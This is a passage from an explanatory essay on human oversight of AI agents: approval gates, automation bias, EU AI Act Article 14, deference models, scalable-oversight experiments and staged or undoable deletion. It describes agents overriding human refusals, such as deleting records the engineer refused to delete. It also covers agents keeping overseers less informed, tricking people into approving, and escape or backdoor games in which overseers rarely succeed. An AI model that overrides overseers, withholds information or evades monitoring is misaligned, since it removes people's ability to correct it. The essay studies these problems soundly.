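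Turan also had three language-model personas, with different attitudes to risk, label the same actions. Their agreement was only moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The pragmatic persona labelled 87 actions safe, and the cautious one labelled 45 safe. Human reviewers might agree more or less than this, but any catch rate depends partly on who decides what counts as dangerous.

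### What European law expects of overseers

The current text of the EU AI Act, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires that people overseeing high-risk systems be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, watch for malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, and override it or stop it with a stop button. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. These requirements apply as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

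Awareness of automation bias is a modest requirement given what Mackworth found about urging people to pay attention, though knowing about a bias isn't quite the same as being urged to pay attention. Laux and Ruschemeier object that the law puts this duty only on the provider, the company that supplies the system. Automation bias also depends on the organisation that uses the system, including how it motivates its staff. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, that organisation's own duty is to choose competent overseers and ensure they have the necessary support.

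Article 14 sets no minimum catch rate, maximum workload or schedule of breaks. Anthropic's testers could read each command and refuse it, but they still approved 86 per cent of the dangerous ones. A regulator could argue that such oversight fails the requirement in the article's first paragraph that oversight be effective. But Laux and Ruschemeier expect automation bias to be hard to prove in a particular case, because proving it requires establishing what the right decision would have been. They suggest that the technical standards written to accompany the Act should refer to the latest research on automation bias.

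For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. A second reviewer helps, but two reviewers can still miss most dangerous commands. If each caught 13.6 per cent and they made their mistakes independently, together they would catch about 25 per cent. Reviewers with similar training would probably catch fewer.

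Many agents fall outside these rules. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that a system is high-risk only if it is part of a regulated product or has an intended use in one of eight listed areas, such as education or the administration of justice. An agent that tidies up a company's databases would usually meet neither condition.

Article 14 does not yet apply, even to high-risk systems. The amending law of July 2026, published on EUR-Lex, postponed it to 2 December 2027 for systems used in the listed areas and to 2 August 2028 for those covered by product-safety law. Systems already on the market before the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

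## What if people cannot judge what the agent proposes?

Suppose the request to delete the database reaches an engineer who is awake, has no other work and reads every word. She joined the company last month and has never heard of the quarterly billing job. She knows the company wants a smaller computing bill and no missing invoices, but she can't tell whether deleting the database will cause invoices to go missing.

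The new engineer needs two kinds of competence to make her decision: competence about goals, which means knowing which outcomes she wants and how much each one matters, and competence about consequences, which means knowing which outcomes a plan will produce. She understands the goals well but can hardly judge the consequences.

In the original off-switch game, the human knows U, the value of the action, so the game doesn't separate knowing what people want from knowing what the action will do. The case for deference rests on the first kind of knowledge, because the agent is unsure what people want and people know better. But knowing U requires both. As agents improve, people will presumably lose their advantage in predicting consequences much faster than their advantage in knowing goals, since they can know that they want their invoices sent without understanding databases.

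### A robot that knows the shelf will collapse

Tong models this split in knowledge. The value of an action is the sum of each possible outcome's probability multiplied by its value to the human. The agent knows the probabilities and the human knows the values, so neither can work out the total alone.

In Tong's main example, a warehouse operator with no background in robotics supervises a robot arm on wheels. The robot proposes to grab an item from a top shelf at high speed. Its cameras and force sensors have detected that a bracket under the shelf has partly collapsed, but the operator can't read the sensor data.

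| Outcome | Value to the operator | Probability if the shelf is sound | Probability if the bracket is failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack topples and blocks the aisle | −1,000 | 0% | 70% |
| Robot drops the item | −700 | 0% | 20% |
| Normal pick, some instability later | 0 | 5% | 10% |
| Faster pick, slightly misaligned | +200 | 15% | 0% |
| Pick 30 per cent faster, no incident | +500 | 80% | 0% |
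| Average value of the grab | | +430 | −840 |

The operator thinks there is a 30 per cent chance of a hazard. By her estimate, the grab has an expected value of 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49, so she allows it. She would refuse only if she thought the chance was above about 34 per cent (430/1,270).

She has reasoned correctly from what she knows. She counts as vigilant in Carey and Everitt's sense because her information favours letting the robot continue. She is better off with the robot on average across sound and broken shelves, but this shelf is broken and the robot has that information.

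Asking the operator doesn't help by itself. In Tong's example, asking a question lowers the payoff by 100. If the operator treats the question as routine, she still expects +49 and approves. The robot can predict this, so it has no reason to accept that loss and grabs the item without asking. An approval gate would force it to ask, but she would approve and the stack would still come down.

Now suppose both sides understand that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard. The question then raises the operator's estimate of the danger from 30 per cent to certainty. The grab is worth −840 to her, so she stops it. Asking is worthwhile if there is more than a 12 per cent chance (100/840) that she would want a hazardous grab stopped. Tong puts that chance at 50 per cent, which makes the shared understanding worth 96 per proposal on average (0.3 × (0.5 × 840 − 100)).

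Tong concludes that designers should make questions credible as warnings, or rare enough to be informative. The database example shows how rare they need to be. Deleting saves $1,000 in 95 per cent of cases and costs $10,000 in the rest, so an engineer with no knowledge of her own should refuse only if the chance of harm is above about 9 per cent. Suppose the agent recognises every harmful deletion and always asks about it. If it also asks about one harmless deletion in ten, each deletion it asks about has a 34 per cent chance of being harmful, and she should refuse. If it asks about more than 53 per cent of the harmless ones, that chance falls below 9 per cent, and she should approve every request.

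If the agent must ask for approval before every irreversible action, a request for approval doesn't indicate that it has found a problem with that particular action. The requirement still works for a reviewer who can judge the action from her own knowledge, such as the engineer who wrote the billing job. For anyone else, the request would have to include any warning separately, for instance by stating what the agent has found and how worried it is.

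People can also learn from accidents. In Tong's example, the same hazard persists from one grab to the next, and a single grab is enough to change the operator's mind. Even an uneventful grab followed by some instability would raise her estimate from 30 to 46 per cent, above her threshold. Learning from accidents is tolerable if the damage is a blocked aisle, but it doesn't help if the first accident is the one that people needed to prevent.

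Tong describes the same problem in software, where a chief executive without technical training supervises a coding agent. The agent proposes to rewrite part of the login system and discovers that the change will expose a timing bug, making logins fail intermittently under heavy use. The executive can't see the bug and approves because the rewrite sounds good on balance.

The remedy depends on the agent noticing the danger and sharing the human's aims. An agent that missed the billing job can't warn the human about it, and an agent that wanted the deletion for some other reason would keep quiet.

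### When each side knows something the other doesn't

An engineer often knows things about a system that an agent has not discovered. In Garber and colleagues' Partially Observable Off-Switch Game, the human and the agent each see only part of the situation. In the main example, the agent has code meant to delete files from the human's computer. The human knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the agent knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code has a payoff of zero.

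| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (the files remain) | +5 |

If the agent always asks, the human learns nothing from the request. On version 1.0 the code is worth −1 on average, so she refuses, and on version 2.0 it is worth +2, so she approves. The average payoff is 1.

The human and the agent do better if the agent runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. She then knows that any request is about modern code, so she can safely refuse on version 1.0 and approve on version 2.0. The average payoff rises to 1.75. The human is better off when the agent sometimes acts without her, even though she is perfectly rational and asking her does not reduce the payoff. If the agent could tell her which code it had, it could go back to always asking, and the payoff would be 2.

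Garber and colleagues prove that if one side knows everything relevant that the other knows, it can make the decision alone without any loss. The agent therefore doesn't need to ask a colleague whose only evidence about the database is what the agent already has. But a person who knows what she wants, when the agent doesn't, still has something to contribute, even if the agent understands the database far better.

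Between these extremes, the agent doesn't reliably defer more when the human knows more. In a variant with three operating-system versions, if the human knows only the first digit of the version number, the agent always asks before running code. If she knows the full number, the best joint plan has the agent run one kind of code without asking, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 1.33.

Limited communication can have the same effect. In another example, the agent may find itself in any of three situations, two of them rare. If it can't send the human a message, its best policy is always to ask. If it can attach one of two labels to its requests, it can use them to tell the rare situations apart and act alone in the common one. The rare situations can be as rare as we like, so this policy can take an agent from always asking to almost never asking. With three labels the agent can report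 everything it sees, and always asking is best again. (With the payoffs that Garber and colleagues chose, an agent with two labels could do equally well by continuing to ask, but raising one payoff slightly breaks the tie.)

A permission prompt with room for one line is a limited channel of this sort. If a company added a short risk label to its prompts, its agents might ask less often, but the company couldn't tell from the number of requests alone whether this was an improvement or a loss of control.

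Garber and colleagues show that giving the human more information can make the outcome worse if, like Tong's operator, she infers nothing from being asked. An agent that wanted only what she wants could therefore have a reason to keep her less informed.

These results assume that the agent makes a single decision, that consulting the human takes no time or effort, and that the two share the same interests. Garber and colleagues leave open how often such cases come up in practice, so the results are better read as counterexamples than as predictions about real agents. They show that giving people more information does not always make agents defer more.

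### Acting on what people meant

An agent that understands consequences better than the human does could also correct her mistakes. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares a robot that follows every order with one that infers what the person wants from her past orders and then picks the best action itself. The person knows her own goals but sometimes gives an order that serves them badly.

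Milli and colleagues prove that if a robot starts from correct assumptions about a person, acting on the preferences it infers never does worse on average than obeying. They also prove that the best possible robot obeys every order only if the person never makes a mistake. They call the extra reward, beyond what an obedient robot would earn, the "autonomy advantage", and a robot can gain it only by sometimes disobeying. The advantage is eventually larger with a person who makes more mistakes, but the robot takes longer to reach it because that person's orders are less informative.

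This division of labour, in which people supply the goals and the machine works out how to achieve them, can fail badly if the robot's model of those goals leaves something out. Milli and colleagues simulated robots choosing among ten actions, each described by a list of features that the human might care about. A robot whose list included irrelevant features still did better than one that simply followed orders. But when the list was missing features that mattered, the robot disobeyed more than it should have and could do worse than the obedient one.

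Suppose an agent has inferred from an engineer's past decisions that she cares about cost and uptime. She refuses to delete an idle database because the law requires the company to keep its records for seven years. The agent does not consider legal duties, so it treats her refusal as a mistake and deletes the records.

Milli and colleagues propose a way for a robot to test whether its list of features that matter to a person is incomplete. A robot using their preferred estimation method should agree with almost any first order, because it has no other evidence about what the person wants. So the robot obeys for a trial period, ten orders in their simulation, and checks how many of those orders it would have followed had each been the first. If it would have rejected many of them, its list is probably missing something, and it keeps obeying. When features were missing, this robot did better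 than one that never checked.

They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow an order, but should err on the side of obedience for now. The robot in their model also sees the features of every action accurately, so it is never wrong about consequences. An agent that doesn't know about the billing job lacks this advantage and should obey the engineer who does.

### Do people improve on a stronger system?

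A reviewer who is worse at the task than the agent can still help by catching the agent's mistakes while leaving its correct decisions alone. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) summarises a 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments on people working with AI, published from 2020 to 2023. On average, the combination did significantly worse than whichever of the two was better alone. It usually beat both when people were better than the AI, but usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

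Teams tended to show performance losses when making decisions and gains when creating content. An approval is a decision, so this finding is discouraging for approval gates. However, the analysis found no overall gain or loss in the studies from 2022 and 2023 alone.

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reported a more hopeful result. People who discussed difficult questions with an unreliable chatbot did substantially better than the chatbot alone and better than they had done without it. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on questions of factual knowledge, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. People may have done better simply by answering the questions they already knew and accepting the model's answer to the rest, a strategy that works only while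 they know things that the model doesn't.

Recchia and colleagues then chose questions whose answers participants were unlikely to know. Each of 192 people answered four two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They knew that the model they could consult, an older ChatGPT model, was usually but not always right. Participants got 55 per cent right on their own and 71 per cent after talking to the model. The model alone got 75 per cent, so participants would have scored significantly higher by accepting its answer every time.

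The model was wrong on one of each person's four questions. In 72 of these 192 cases (37.5 per cent), the participant still ended up with the right answer. But the overall score implies that participants also went wrong about 18 per cent of the time when the model was right. Since the model was right three times as often as it was wrong, participants replaced more correct answers with wrong ones than the reverse.

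Only some of the catches resulted from good judgement. In 20 of the 72 cases, the model simply gave the right answer during the conversation. In 40, people got the model to contradict itself, pieced the answer together through different lines of questioning, or both. So a careful non-expert can sometimes find errors in an expert system's answers. The chance of a bonus payment made no measurable difference.

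A more recent comparison, from medicine, shows a much larger gap in ability. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) describes MAI-DxO, a system that works through a case step by step, asking questions and ordering tests. It simulates a panel of clinical experts (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*). The system correctly diagnosed 83 per cent of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while general physicians with access to reference materials correctly diagnosed 36 per cent. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80 and 47 per cent.

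A Korean news report, 박 (2026), *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, adds that physicians without reference materials got 22 per cent of the hard cases right. Textbooks and internet searches therefore helped considerably but closed less than a quarter of the gap. The report also cites an objection from the technology site TechCrunch that hospitals would give such cases to specialists or a team. A specialist might do far better than 36 per cent in her own field.

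The study compares doctors with the system but doesn't test what happens when a doctor can overrule it. Suppose a doctor reviewed 100 of its diagnoses on the hard cases, 17 of them wrong. If she corrected 36 per cent of the wrong ones, she would fix about six. But if she also overturned more than six of the 83 correct diagnoses, or about 7 per cent, she would make the results worse overall. Even the 36 per cent is probably too high, because the cases the system gets wrong may well be the hardest ones for her too. Microsoft has begun a study with real patients at a Boston hospital, which may provide better evidence.

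A doctor would still have a part in the decision even if a diagnostic system were always right. A correct diagnosis doesn't settle whether a frail patient wants a risky operation, and the patient and her doctor may know more about that than any such system. They could accept the system's diagnosis, and it could still defer to them on treatment.

### Work that is hard to score

A reviewer who catches few mistakes could improve if someone told her which ones she had missed, but for a growing share of agents' work, nobody can easily do that. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a report for METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that public models are rapidly getting better at the kinds of work that AI research involves. They add in the report's full title that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure".

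Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes METR's tests of models on tasks that depend on judgement. Models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One likely reason is that developers can use automatic checks to train models in coding and mathematics, but nobody has such a check for choosing a good research direction.

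Where no machine can check the answer, experienced people still seem to be better judges than the models. But METR's staff are specialists judging work in their own field, and scoring it took them time. Most companies can't spare an expert for each proposal. If models overtake the experts in these areas too, it will be harder to notice than it was in mathematics.

### Helping people to judge

The main reply is that people can have help judging. Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for methods that let a weaker judge supervise a stronger system. In critique, another model looks for flaws in a proposal. In debate, two models argue opposite sides in front of a judge. Decomposition splits a question into parts small enough for a person to answer. With a machine-checked proof, a simple program does the checking.

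A critic could have helped the new engineer by telling her that a billing job reads the database every quarter and showing her the line of code. She could have confirmed this in a minute without knowing anything else about billing. It would be much harder for a critic to show her that nothing uses the database, because no single line of code proves that. Critique is therefore better at exposing a bad plan than at establishing that a plan is safe.

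She would decompose the question by asking separately whether any program connects to the database, whether any scheduled job will need it and whether the law requires the company to keep it. A different colleague could answer each question. But if nobody thinks to ask about scheduled jobs, the deletion may still be a disaster even though every answer was correct.

The measured benefits so far are modest. Half of Recchia and colleagues' participants read the model's arguments for both possible answers before talking with it, which amounts to a debate with one turn each. They did better than the other participants when the model was wrong, but their overall score of 73 per cent was not significantly better than the other participants' 69 per cent, and no better than the model's 75 per cent. In a second study, people could check a model's long answers by searching the internet, and some also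 got guidance from the model on how to check them. The guidance gave no overall advantage, and both groups became more confident in the answers after their research, including the wrong ones.

Advice from a single model may become less useful as the model gets better at arguing. Recchia and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Khan and colleagues in which a model argued for an assigned answer, right or wrong. Judges agreed more often with stronger models and became less accurate as a result. Debate is meant to prevent this by giving the other side an equally capable advocate.

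Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how quickly oversight breaks down as the gap in ability widens. They had language models play four different games between an overseer and an opponent, and gave each model a separate Elo rating for each role. In the Elo system, which is also used in chess, a player rated 400 points below an opponent can expect to win about one game in eleven. The researchers then estimated how well oversight would work if the opponent's general ability were 400 points above the overseer's.

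| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the correct side after hearing both | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify a secret saboteur among the players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden fault in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Prevent a fictional AI from escaping | 9.4% |

Debate's 51.7 per cent is much higher than the other results, but a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time, so it is almost no better than guessing.

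These estimates already allow for oversight in stages, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a still stronger one. Smaller gaps between models make each stage easier, but every stage has to succeed. If each of three stages worked 90 per cent of the time, all three would work only 73 per cent of the time.

The trend with ability is more encouraging for debate. More capable judges did better, while more capable debaters gained almost nothing, presumably because each faced an equally capable opponent. In the Backdoor Code game, extra ability helped opponents more than overseers because more capable opponents more often produced a hidden fault that worked. Their faults were no harder to detect.

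The overseers were also models, so these results don't measure people directly. Engels and colleagues note that many of the hidden faults would be obvious to a human, so a programmer might do better than 10 per cent. But real attackers can spread a fault over several files, and real debaters might cooperate to mislead the judge. The models were also acting out their roles on instruction. The percentages are therefore rough, but low enough that nobody should assume a second model will make up for a reviewer's lack of knowledge.

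### Where checking is easier than finding

Mathematics shows how useful a good check can be. In November 2026, the start-up Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about quantum computers. The theorem implies that, on most random inputs, a quantum computer can't answer a yes-or-no question with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer needs. The Quantum Insider (2026) reports in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* that the company's system, which ran an unreleased Anthropic model, found the proof on the third day of a run.

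Researchers failed for years to prove the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, but checking the proof did not require comparable talent. *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that the proof has a certificate from Lean, a proof checker. Lean checks every step, so the check works even if the prover is cleverer than every human or is trying to deceive them. Human experts have also gone through the proof and understood it, so they know why the theorem is true.

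People still have to check that the formal statement in Lean means what they intended. If somebody leaves out a condition, the machine may correctly prove a different theorem. This check is about the person's goal, and it requires reading far fewer lines than checking the proof would. For a theorem, then, the human can supply the goal and leave everything else to the checker, which is close to what deference theory originally assumed.

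Ordinary software allows partial checks. The agent could run its deletion on a copy of the company's systems, or search all the company's code for any program that refers to the database. A machine can run both checks in minutes. Either might have revealed the billing job, but neither would reveal an accountant who opens the database by hand every January.

Many other tasks have no quick check. A hospital may learn whether a treatment was right only months later, and may never learn what would have happened without it. Good decisions about whether to hire someone, how to answer an angry customer or which research direction to pursue depend on how people will react, and sometimes on what they will turn out to want. A company can write a precise test for such work, but an agent that passes it may still have done the wrong thing. Reviewers have to rely on their own experience or, where they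 have none, on a warning from the agent, which it may not give.

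## Can an agent defer without asking every time?

Once an engineer has answered questions about forty idle databases, an agent should be able to handle many of the next forty without her. If it asks only about cases that her earlier answers don't settle, she has fewer interruptions and more time for each question. But the agent has to identify those cases, and it can't do that by trial and error when an action is irreversible.

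### Learning from a mentor

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) model this question mathematically in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*. At each of T steps, an agent faces a situation and either acts alone or asks a mentor, who shows it what she would do. Every action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe (irreparable harm) at that step, and the product of the probabilities for the actions taken is the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe over all T steps. The agent's regret is the mentor's chance minus its own. The agent never sees these probabilities, because in real life people find out only whether a disaster happened. It can therefore learn only by asking.

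The agent also needs a reason to think that an answer about one database applies to another. Plaut and colleagues assume "local generalization", which means that copying the mentor's action from a similar situation is almost as safe as doing what she would do now. The extra risk is at most a constant, L, times the distance between the two situations.

Even with this assumption, the paper's first theorem shows that if the share of steps at which the agent asks falls towards zero as T grows, the agent's worst-case regret approaches 1. This means that, in the worst case, the agent almost certainly causes a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided.

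The proof divides the situations into many sections and lets the right action vary between them without any pattern, so an answer in one section doesn't help in another. Suppose there are 10,000 equally common sections and the agent asks 1,000 times in a million steps. It never asks about at least 9,000 of the sections, and if it guesses between two actions there, it gets about 450,000 steps wrong. Local generalization limits the average risk of catastrophe from each mistake to 1 in 40,000 if L is 1 and situations range from 0 to 1. But after 450,000 such mistakes, the chance of having avoided catastrophe is only about 1 in 77,000.

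The agent can do better if the mentor's behaviour follows a pattern it can learn. Suppose it knows that she follows one of 1,024 rules. If it always chose the answer given by most of the rules that still fit, and learned the right answer after each guess, every mistake would eliminate at least half of the remaining rules. It would make at most ten mistakes, whatever order the cases came in. Plaut and colleagues also allow infinite sets of rules, provided that either there is a similar limit on mistakes, or a weaker condition holds and situations arrive with enough randomness. For these mentors, they give an algorithm whose regret and rate of asking both approach zero as T grows.

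The algorithm gives each candidate rule a weight. At random steps, it asks the mentor what to do and uses her answer to update the weights. At other steps, it picks a rule, favouring those with more weight, and works out which action follows from it. If the mentor has already chosen that action in a similar enough situation, the agent takes it. Otherwise it asks her. Learning limits the number of mistakes, and asking about unfamiliar situations limits how dangerous each mistake can be, so the total extra risk is at most the product of these two limits.

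### When mistakes change what comes next

The first model is only about avoiding catastrophe. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) consider an agent that also has a task to perform. Its actions affect which situations it meets later, and nobody resets the environment after a mistake. In their simplest example, the agent has two untried actions and no way to tell which is better. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. Some earlier research would count an agent that chose wrongly as successful, because from then on it does as well as anyone could in its position. Plaut and colleagues instead compare it with a mentor who started from the same place.

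Their proof starts with a learner that receives every correct answer and adapts it to receive only some. It then has the learner ask about unfamiliar situations, which limits the extra risk of catastrophe. Finally, it shows that any agent with a low enough limit on this risk also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor. The total shortfall is at most T + 1 times that limit.

If a single number describes each situation, the guarantee is quite good. If we ignore constants and logarithms, an agent that works for 100 million steps makes about 100 mistakes, each adding a risk of at most 1 in 10,000. The total extra risk is about 1 per cent, and the agent asks at about 1 per cent of steps.

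Most situations take more than one number to describe. When describing a situation takes n numbers, the limits on the extra risk and on the share of steps on which the agent asks a question both shrink in proportion to T^(−1/(2n+2)).

| Numbers needed to describe a situation (n) | Limit after a million steps | Steps needed to reach 1 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2% | 100 million |
| 2 | 10% | 1 trillion |
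| 5 | 32% | 10^24 |
| 10 | 53% | 10^44 |

These are worst-case limits, and Plaut and colleagues expect that an agent that could learn from a record of past decisions would need to ask far fewer questions. But they say their algorithm isn't ready for practical use.

The limit on questions also grows with the variety of situations. If ten numbers describe each situation and the range of every number doubles, part of the limit grows about a thousandfold. An agent in a company that keeps adopting new kinds of software may therefore keep asking almost as often as it did at first. That is inconvenient, but the first theorem shows how dangerous it could be to stop asking.

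The agent must also recognise unfamiliar situations perfectly. Suppose it compares databases by size, owner and days since last use. The database that the quarterly billing job reads looks the same on those measures as the idle ones the engineer has already let the agent delete, so the agent deletes it without asking. Including scheduled jobs in the comparison would prevent this, but somebody has to know that they matter.

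### An agent that assumes the worst

An earlier proposal doesn't need a measure of similarity. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that assigns a probability to each of many possible models of the world. It takes the most probable models until their combined probability reaches a threshold β, say 99 per cent, and chooses the plan with the best worst-case result among them. It asks the mentor when she might do considerably better than this plan, or when even this plan might turn out to be worth nothing.

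Cohen and Hutter prove that this agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor and that its probability of asking falls to zero. They also prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably never causes an unprecedented event on its own.

Suppose the company has never permanently lost its billing records. One of the agent's models matches the real world exactly until such a loss and predicts zero reward forever afterwards. Until the loss happens, the agent's observations fit this model as well as they fit the truth, so the agent can't rule it out. If β is high enough to include the model, any plan that would lose the records has a worst case of zero. The agent therefore chooses another plan or asks, even if nobody has told it that losing the records would be bad.

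The probability that the agent ever causes the loss on its own is at most (1 − β)/w, where w is the probability the agent initially gave that model. If w is one in a million, β must be 99.999999 per cent to keep this limit at 1 per cent. Designers who can't describe a disaster in advance presumably can't work out its w, so they would have to guess how much pessimism is enough.

The agent is also idealised, because its calculations are intractable unless the set of models is very simple. Unlike Plaut and colleagues, Cohen and Hutter can't say how soon the questions become rare.

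### What kind of mentor?

All these results assume that the mentor answers every question before the agent has to act. A step can last as long as the agent can safely wait, which could be days for an idle database but not for a disk that is filling up. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that a mentor may not always be available and leave learning without one to future work.

The guarantees also depend on how safe the mentor is. If she has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe at each step, she has a 37 per cent chance of getting through 1,000 steps without one, and an agent with zero regret does no better. Plaut and colleagues think high-stakes applications need a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid an application if no such mentor exists. They also assume that the mentor follows a fixed policy, which rules out her becoming careless after many questions.

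In one respect, though, a mentor has an easier task than someone approving actions, because she chooses an action herself instead of judging the agent's. Cohen and Hutter point out that a person may fail to recognise a complicated series of actions that leads to disaster, even if we could trust her never to stumble into it herself. The new engineer who can't tell whether a deletion is safe might leave the database alone if the choice were hers. But as the agent learns, a growing share of its questions are about unfamiliar cases, where the mentor is also most likely to lack the knowledge to choose well.

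*A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) drops the assumption that the expert is right. Its algorithm learns when to ask an expert and how to correct the answer. Its total extra loss, compared with the best available way of doing both, grows roughly with the square root of the number of decisions, so the average extra loss per decision shrinks towards zero. This is useful when mistakes are tolerable, but not when a single one is catastrophic. An agent that corrects the engineer's answers has also stopped deferring to her, since it might override a refusal.

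### Acting on predicted approval

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed "approval-directed agents", which predict how a person would rate each possible action if she thought about it carefully, and take the one with the highest predicted rating. The agent doesn't have to ask her, so she doesn't need to be available. *Act-based approval-directed agents, for IDA skeptics*, a blog post that defends a version of the idea, argues that real people couldn't do the rating themselves, because a person considers several plans a second in daily life and a powerful AI system would probably need billions or trillions of evaluations.

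Relying on predicted approval might also give an agent less reason to manipulate people. If the agent wanted the engineer's actual approval, it might trick her into giving it. But if it judges plans by what she would think of them now, a plan to trick her scores badly, because she wouldn't want to be tricked. The post compares this to someone who takes pride in being honest because a person he admires values honesty. He won't deceive that person to win praise, even if he is sure it would work.

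Safety then depends on how accurate the prediction is. The post leaves open what happens when the agent's learned version of the person differs from the real one. Asking the real engineer would expose the difference, but an agent that relies on its prediction could repeat the same mistake indefinitely.

In a comment on the website Arbital, Christiano summarises an objection by Eliezer Yudkowsky, another AI safety researcher. A system that predicts people might learn that they approve of whatever maximises some measure of value, but get the measure slightly wrong. It could predict correctly in every case people had checked and still end up killing its users.

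More ordinary errors are enough to cause trouble. Anthropic's testers approved 86 per cent of the dangerous commands they saw, so a system that predicted their clicks perfectly would approve the same ones. The agent is supposed to predict the engineer's considered opinion, but the company's logs mostly record what she clicked when she was busy. Her considered opinion is also limited by what she knows, so even a perfect prediction of it won't protect the database if she has never heard of the billing job.

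The agent must also predict how strongly the engineer would object. If it is 95 per cent sure that a database is idle, she would probably approve the deletion if she knew the truth. But if a wrong deletion costs $50,000, as in the first version of the example, deleting the database because she would probably approve loses $1,550 on average.

Some agents predict the person's choice and ask when the prediction is uncertain. The agent in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) deliberately underestimates the probability of each action the person might take and uses the leftover probability to ask her. Suppose the person is an engineer, and one plausible model of her gives a 90 per cent chance that she will delete a database, while another gives 60 per cent. The agent takes the lower estimate for each action, so it deletes the database with probability 60 per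 cent, leaves it alone with probability 10 per cent and asks her with the remaining 30 per cent. It asks less as it learns which model is right. Cohen and colleagues prove that questions quickly become rarer, and that events that would be unlikely with the person in charge also have a limited probability under the agent.

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) compares two principles for keeping an agent close to what a person would do. Ordinary predictions of the person's behavior support "Don't do anything [that you know] I would never do", which still permits actions the agent knows little about. The paper argues for pessimistic predictions, which rule out those actions by supporting "Don't do anything I might never do", but notes that a continuing need for human oversight may be a significant drawback. The human overseer gets fewer questions than if the agent asked every time,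 but still has to be available to answer them.

### Moving the decision to a better time

Simpler measures leave the decision with a real person but let her make it during working hours.

The agent could send the engineer one plan at four in the afternoon instead of sixty messages overnight. She is at her desk then and has time to read it, so deference depends less on her being reachable and quick. The plan also takes less of her attention than sixty requests, and people do seem to engage with plans, since Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of them.

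However, a single approval now covers many actions. If each of the sixty databases independently has a 5 per cent chance of being in use, the chance that at least one is in use is about 95 per cent. A good plan would therefore include checks, such as searching the company's code for each database's name, and leave out any database that turned up. The engineer still needs to know which checks matter.

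The situation may also change between the approval and the deletion. Lecture slides from UT Austin recommend that a program state the effect it intends, get approval, check again just before acting and then keep a receipt. The program verifies the receipt against the real world instead of relying on the agent's account. For the database, the second check could confirm that the command contains the right identifier and that nothing has connected since four o'clock.

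The engineer could instead write rules in advance. For example, the agent may delete test databases that nobody has used for 100 days, must never delete customer records, and has to ask about everything else. When a rule covers the case, she doesn't need to be reachable, quick or attentive when the agent acts. But she needs more foresight than at an approval gate, because she has to anticipate cases she hasn't seen. A 60-day limit would let the agent delete a database that a quarterly billing job uses. A 100-day limit would protect that database, but not one that an accountant opens by hand every January. Deference was attractive partly because people could object to things that nobody had foreseen, and fixed rules remove that opportunity.

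Rules also apply only where somebody has built them in. In an example from UT Austin slides, a grading program sends marks directly to the university's course software, bypassing the agent's permission rules. According to the slides, unattended systems "have no one to ask", so a rule requiring such a system to ask works only if the system waits safely until someone is there.

Staged execution splits a deletion into steps, all of which are easy to reverse except the last. The agent might first disconnect the database, then delete it five weeks later if nobody has complained. If the billing job runs every 91 days and last ran 60 days ago, it will fail about 31 days after the disconnection. Somebody can then reconnect the database and rerun the job. Staging gives people weeks to respond and makes up for missing knowledge, because the failure reveals a dependency nobody remembered. But the wait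 has to be long enough. A 48-hour delay, like the one Railway introduced, would have ended four weeks before the billing job failed.

Undo works in a similar way. If the company keeps a copy of each deleted database for five weeks, a deletion becomes permanent after five weeks instead of at once. The engineer can be slow, be on holiday for a fortnight, or even have approved the deletion by mistake, and still save the data. But somebody has to notice the error before the copy expires.

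Suppose a harmful deletion costs $10,000 if it is permanent and $500 if someone restores the data in time. If 5 per cent of deletions are harmful, the expected loss per deletion is $500 without undo. It falls to about $358 if people notice 30 per cent of harmful deletions in time, and to about $73 if they notice 90 per cent. At 90 per cent, it isn't worth spending $100 to wake an engineer, even one who always decides correctly. Undo can therefore justify asking less often when people reliably notice harm in time, but it does little if nobody monitors the deletions.

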